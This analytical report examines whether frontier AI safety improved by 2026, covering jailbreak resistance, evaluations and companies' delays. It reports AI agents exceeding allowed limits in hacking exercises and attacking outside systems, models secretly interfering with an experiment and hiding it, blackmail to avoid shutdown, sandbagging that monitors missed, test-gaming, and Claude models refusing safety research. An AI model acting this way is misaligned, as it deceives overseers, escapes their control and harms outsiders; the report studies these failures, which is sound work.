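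OpenAI has published the clearest numbers on how models respond to users in crisis. In October 2025 it reported that, in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 responded as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. This is a substantial gain, but OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a good answer. Results from an outside body that ran the same test on every model generation since 2023 would be better evidence, but none are available.

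### Resistance to misuse

The best independent evidence of improvement is for resistance to misuse. AISI's experts look for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. They needed 10 minutes to find one that worked reliably for biological misuse on one leading model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI does not name the models, so some of the difference may be due to different companies making them rather than improvement over time.

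The gains are uneven. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models remain much easier to misuse, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Attacks are also improving, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems.

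Davies attributes the progress to companies' effort and investment, for example in separate programs that screen conversations, rather than to smarter models. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, which supports his view.

A comparison by the research nonprofit FAR.AI also suggests that developers' effort matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for four models, using the same tools on each. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Every weakness was of a known type that other developers already had defenses against.

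### Agents that break rules

AISI also gives AI agents hacking exercises with rules about which systems they may attack. An agent cheats if it goes outside those limits or takes a forbidden shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that all five models it tested tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not try more or less often overall. When AISI asked the models afterward, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

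The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates based on 475 runs per model. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Among Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Chance could easily explain the differences between models from the same company, so these figures do not show progress across OpenAI's three generations.

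OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted forbidden attacks more often than either Sol or GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulations, but did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests.

Anthropic's record is also uneven. It examined its models back to the Claude 4 series of 2025 for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets a task continue, and found that the problem had generally declined. But Claude Mythos 5, which took most of the forbidden actions in AISI's July 2026 test, did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was.

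Developers have been more successful against failures they already know about. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. It then trained its models specifically against this behavior, and Leike reports that the rate has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has to help run an experiment it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, in one run. Open interference was common, occurring in 8 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.5, 13 with Opus 4.6, 2 with Opus 4.7 and 5 with Opus 4.8. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models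 by these rates, partly because they developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Other sabotage tests were more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company and confirmed no case of sabotaged safety research, though two Claude models often refused to help. By December 2025, AISI had also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly. Eleven months later, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

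Rinehart, writing in April 2026 mainly about the previous year's models, warned that the trend might not continue. The later results justify his warning, at least for agents.

### Tests that change and models that notice them

A test becomes less informative once developers train against it. A near-zero blackmail rate still indicates progress on blackmail, but it is no longer much evidence of how a model will behave in situations its developer hasn't anticipated. Testers therefore have to write new scenarios, which makes scores harder to compare over time. Anthropic added 70 of Petri's 181 scenarios in January 2026, so comparing earlier models with later ones requires retesting the earlier models on the new version.

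Small changes in test setup can affect measured safety more than a generation of model development. *Proprietary Problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3% against GPT-5.4, while attacks over a conversation succeeded 11% and 25% of the time. Turning on reasoning mode in one Grok model lowered its failure rate in conversations by 45 percentage points. Anthropic ran its Petri comparison with reasoning turned off for its own and OpenAI's models, so customers who turn it on may see different behavior.

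Models can also recognize a test and behave better than they otherwise would. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, its models mentioned being tested about half as often. Most models misbehaved at about the same rate as before, which suggests that recognizing tests had not improved the scores much. However, Anthropic could count only cases in which a model mentioned being tested. Some of the realistic scenarios also hid the opportunity to misbehave among ordinary details, and models that missed it scored as well as models that noticed it and behaved well.

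Leike gives another reason to think that test recognition had a limited effect. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and removed that data. The finished model suspected tests less and also misbehaved less. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs, compared with four of the other eight. It may have treated the scenario as a story, in which case the result is weak evidence of what it would do at a real company.

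OpenAI tracks a related behavior called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In the change log for GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation, OpenAI says it measures only the metagaming that appears in a model's written reasoning. It also reports there that it removed a chart comparing models on this measure because the chart caused confusion, and that it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. Anyone tracking a trend across such documents has to check which version each number came from.

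### A lower rate and a higher total

Even a perfect test of how often a model misbehaves would not settle whether AI does less harm. The total depends on three quantities:

total harm = number of tasks × share of tasks with a harmful action × average harm per action

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new agent takes harmful actions a quarter as often as the old one. Because it is more capable, customers give it five times as many tasks, and each harmful action does three times as much damage.

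| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 5 million |
| Tasks with a harmful action | 1% | 0.25% |
| Average harm per action | $100 | $300 |
| Harm per task | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Total harm per month | $1 million | $3.75 million |

The developer can truthfully report a 75% fall in the rate of harmful actions. A customer is also slightly better off, because average harm per task falls by a quarter. But total harm nearly quadruples, and if much of it falls on outsiders, the customer has little reason to object. The extra tasks also bring benefits, so the rise in total harm does not prove that society is worse off.

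AISI warns in its study of cheating that the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. This is a practical concern because capability has grown quickly. AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and more than 40% by mid-2025. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues that models across the field have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

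### Developers with different customers

If business buyers reward safety more than consumers do, companies that sell mostly to businesses should have safer models. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, while OpenAI and Google also serve very large numbers of consumers, and xAI reaches many of its users through X. The tests from the summer of 2026 allow a rough comparison.

| Developer | Runs with cheating (AISI) | Cost of finding a reliable jailbreak (FAR.AI) | Runs with unauthorized interference (Lynch and colleagues) |
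|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8–9% | Above $14,000 | 2 to 13 of 20, depending on the model |
| OpenAI | 11–14% | Above $14,000 | 5 to 7 of 20 |
| Google | Not included | Under $300 | 8 and 19 of 20 |
| xAI | Not included | Under $300 | 3 of 20 |

The first column fits the prediction. Anthropic's two models together cheated in 8.4% of runs and OpenAI's three in 12.7%, a gap too large to be chance if the runs were independent. The other columns do not fit it well. Despite its consumer business, OpenAI matched Anthropic on misuse, as it had in the Petri audit. Google sells to many businesses, but its model was far easier to misuse. Grok did badly on deception and misuse but interfered less than most models in the sabotage scenario. That may be because it follows instructions more closely, or because it is less likely to act on objections to an experiment.

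Even a clearer pattern would not show that customers caused it. Safety-minded staff founded Anthropic before it had customers, and businesses that care about safety may have chosen it for that reason. The companies also differ in their researchers, their training data and how much they work on safeguards. Anthropic built Petri and employs some of the researchers behind the sabotage scenario, so it may understand its own models' weaknesses on such tests better than its rivals understand theirs. Stronger evidence would come from outside tests of one company's models before and after a sudden change in its customers or legal duties, with little else changing.

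### What pressure can explain and what training can

Government attention, fear of a catastrophe and the developers' own convictions seem to explain the stronger safeguards against misuse better than general training or customer demand does. Companies have concentrated on biological weapons, which are prominent in their safety frameworks and in the EU's Code of Practice. The safeguards are hard to attribute to better general training because they depend so heavily on targeted spending, and hard to attribute to customer demand because most of the people they protect take no part in the sale. The law had not imposed an effective minimum by July 2026. Google and xAI had both signed the Code's safety chapter, but their models were still at least 40 times cheaper to break than the best ones. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers a few days after FAR.AI published its results.

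Of the improvements, the one in crisis conversations most closely matches the lawsuits and publicity of 2025. OpenAI reported it about two months after the Raines sued, and their case centered on the same kind of conversation. The company had presumably begun some of the work earlier.

Greater honesty in agents matches what business buyers want, because an agent that lies about finished work is a poor worker. But it could also have come from better training alone. Leike says simple interventions, such as adding examples of good conduct to a model's training, work very well. Anthropic has since had AI agents develop training methods against ten known alignment failures. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. When a fix is this easy, weak pressure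 is enough to get developers to apply it, and a developer might do so with no outside pressure.

Leike adds that it would be just as easy to train Claude to be malicious. Better methods therefore make a model's behavior depend more on what its developer wants. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, sycophancy did not decline along with deception, although developers can train against both. This suggests that better methods don't fully explain recent progress. Of these models' faults, sycophancy is the one users are least inclined to punish.

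## How much speed companies gave up for safety

Many of the improvements in model behavior took few resources, so cases where safety slows a developer down are a harder test of Hendrycks's judgment. A developer that waits gives its rivals a chance to overtake it.

### More releases and less time to test them

Leading developers now release models more often than they did in 2023 and 2024.

| Developer | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
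|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5: 29 months, ending August 2025 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra: 13 months, with at least five numbered versions in between |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4: 14 months, ending May 2025 | At least seven more versions of Opus in the next 18 months |
| Google | Gemini 1 to Gemini 2: 12 months, ending December 2024 | Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: about 11 months, ending in autumn 2026 |
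| xAI | Grok 1 to Grok 2: 9 months, ending August 2024 | Grok 3 to Grok 4: 5 months, ending July 2025 |

A small update may need less testing than a new generation of model, and frequent releases let a company correct faults sooner. But frequent releases also weaken any penalty that arrives late. Sewell Setzer's mother waited about 15 months after his death for a ruling that let her lawsuit continue. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about seven new versions in that time.

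The limited public evidence on testing time supports the same conclusion. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to check o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is probably true, but automated tests mostly find the kinds of failure their designers anticipated. Anthropic's own audits before release failed to show how reckless Claude Mythos 5 could be.

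Waiting also leaves a company further behind than it used to, because rivals make more progress in the same time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report on public models, estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two forecasters' estimates of the doubling time, 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5.

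The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month trend holds, a developer that made no progress would fall about 8% behind in task length after two weeks and about 23% behind after six weeks. After six months, its rivals' models would handle tasks three times as long.

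### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first safety framework to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. It weakened the promise in stages. In October 2024, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

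In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made its next security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It then applied that standard to Opus 4, along with new filters to block help with biological weapons.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under the replacement, it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular risk reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarizes the company's argument that the world ends up less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race.

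OpenAI's December 2023 framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, and from developing one further if its risk remained critical. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks.

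Such clauses are reasonable in one respect. If a reckless competitor has already released a dangerous model, one more company's restraint prevents little extra harm and may send customers to the competitor. But the clauses also tie a company's safeguards to those of its least careful serious rival, and the company itself decides whether the rival's protections are comparable. If every developer has a similar clause, one developer that weakens its safeguards can release all the others from their commitments. State laws now require developers to explain such changes publicly, but not to get anyone's approval for them.

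The direction changed after the agent incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced broader monitoring of training and a plan to revise the framework again. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on a framework that would make this a requirement for itself.

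### Delays that companies accepted

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because it would not be able to recall the model's parameters once people had downloaded them. It released the model less than four weeks later.

The following June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the plan was to approve access customer by customer. No federal law on frontier AI required OpenAI to agree, but a company that wants government contracts and favorable rules has other reasons to cooperate.

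On August 7, 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework defines that level roughly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. This is the best example of a safety framework working as intended. OpenAI wrote the rule in 2023, when following it required no sacrifice, and still followed it when that meant slowing a model.

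The length of that delay is unknown because OpenAI had set no release date. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) that the model was at the critical level, judged its new safeguards sufficient and promised a release soon. It had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. If OpenAI suspended that run right after the July alert about Hugging Face, the suspension lasted almost six weeks.

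OpenAI also accepted an ongoing increase in computing. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A rival without this monitoring could do the same work with about 17% less computing.

The time seems to have improved safety somewhat. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than Sol in AISI's simulations, so OpenAI's result doesn't prove that Astra is safe.

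Anthropic initially declined to follow, saying on August 14 that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two and a half weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents with its own agents.

| Delay | Length | Stated reason | Likeliest source of pressure |
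|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Under four weeks | More safety tests | The company's own judgment |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Staggered release | Security concerns | Informal government request |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks for some runs, longer for the largest | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities | Public incident and staff |
| Astra, August 2026 | Unknown | Possible critical hacking ability | OpenAI's own framework |
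| Anthropic's riskier training, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Agents' unauthorized actions | Public incident and staff |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Higher standard for security and alignment | The company's own judgment and staff |

None of these delays followed a verdict, a fine or the loss of a large customer. Buyers may even have limited the delays. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look careful about safety without slowing so much that customers switch to a more capable product. Business buyers may like a supplier with a reputation for safety, but they did not ask either company to wait.

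### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced its largest voluntary delay. It had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

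In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He urged every frontier company to act as if that breach had happened to it. The breach therefore probably contributed to Anthropic's decision, even though no new failure at Anthropic did.

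Some people doubted that Anthropic would give up any speed. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*) that he did not consider the company's talk of coordination "a genuine call to slow down". After the November announcement, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the announced delay would slow Anthropic much less than it appears to. Outsiders cannot check this from the essay, but assessors with access to Anthropic's computing records might be able to.

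Amodei calls a six-week training delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

That figure comes from the group's simulation of how AI development speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. The forecasters added the six-week delay to the simulation but let other research and development continue. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can presumably use whatever its researchers discovered in the meantime, so it recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The calculation also depends on the group's assumptions about how much AI accelerates research,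 which nobody has yet been able to test over a full development cycle.

The 14-day wait would recur with every new model, so the delays would add up. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, based on a separate run of the group's model. The effect stays modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might provide an extra year or two. These measures would achieve far less, even at the 60 to 90 days he now proposes for legislation.

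If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its weights harder to steal, the delay could prevent serious harm even if it does not postpone dangerous capabilities. The forecast cannot measure that benefit, and neither can anyone outside the company until the new model exists.

The speed Anthropic gave up for safety also looks smaller compared with how much it has sped up overall. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At twice the earlier speed, Anthropic could stop all research for six weeks of the year and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

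Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The cause of the rise is hard to tell because the shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish how they normally move. Still, the rise suggests that a frontier developer can announce a delay of this size without alarming investors.

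### Employees who can leave

Askell and colleagues described market forces, courts and regulators as pressures for safety in 2019. They did not include employees, who may explain more of these delays. Employees see failures that customers and regulators never hear about, and a frontier developer would struggle to replace its best researchers quickly.

Amodei writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has an interest in believing this, since it justifies Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for the job, and so mislead the other companies about how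 much it matters.

Resignations put pressure on companies to slow down. By August 2026, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other prominent safety figures. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

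These autumn resignations cannot have caused the July and August pauses, but they may have influenced Anthropic's delay in November. Coxon's departure drew wide public attention to the risks of AI, and Anthropic had more than two months to respond before it announced the delay. Amodei does not give resignations as a reason. He and other Anthropic leaders had also signed the employees' letter in July, so management and staff at least partly agreed.

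Staff pressure for safety can weaken when the employees who apply it resign. On October 8, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If safety-minded employees follow that advice, their departures may embarrass the companies, but the people who remain will probably object less to the next risky release. A company could also reduce the influence of its safety staff without anyone resigning. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

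Many employees evidently think the delays so far are too small. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some want training to stop. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, but neither company denied that the problem exists. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

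### Outsiders with a desk inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders see what their employees see. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

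In the first results from this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and an assessor might well agree with it, but it means that competition limits what the public can learn about its effects.

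METR at least had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. An embedded assessor could not make a company delay, but it could use the same right to say whether the company had stopped a training run, which would make a promise to delay easier for rivals to believe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

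### Models that nobody can buy

The employees' fears have led to a debate about whether companies should keep future frontier models internal. Mills reports that some people favor this and would give customers only the products that those models make possible. An internal model cannot flatter the public or help a criminal who has no access to it, but someone could steal it, and it can still attack outsiders, as OpenAI's unreleased models did at Hugging Face.

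A company that keeps a model internal also avoids much of the pressure on released ones. The model has no customers to lose, and outside testers cannot compare it with its rivals. Product liability law generally applies to products supplied to others, and Europe's new directive covers only products on the market. Someone harmed by the model could still sue for negligence. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they comply with AI legislation. That would preserve some of the pressure, but a victim would first have to discover which company's model was responsible.

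Some market pressure would remain, because the company has to earn the money for its research. If an internal model designed a faulty product, customers could reject the product. But they would be judging the model's output in one narrow use, and would learn little about whether it obeys its operators or tampers with their experiments.

An internal model can still spread in Hendrycks's sense, because developers can carry it forward into later systems. A model that writes the training code and chooses the data for its successor can greatly influence that successor even if it has no customers. The developer alone then selects which models spread, and it has strong reasons to favor whichever model speeds up research most.

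Anthropic's new restrictions could have this effect unintentionally. The pause on general release has no fixed end, while the ban on using a new model for capabilities research lasts 14 days. A model could therefore help build its successor for months before ordinary customers could discover its faults. Until then, only the company's staff, its embedded assessors and any government with access to unreleased models could notice a fault and object. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."
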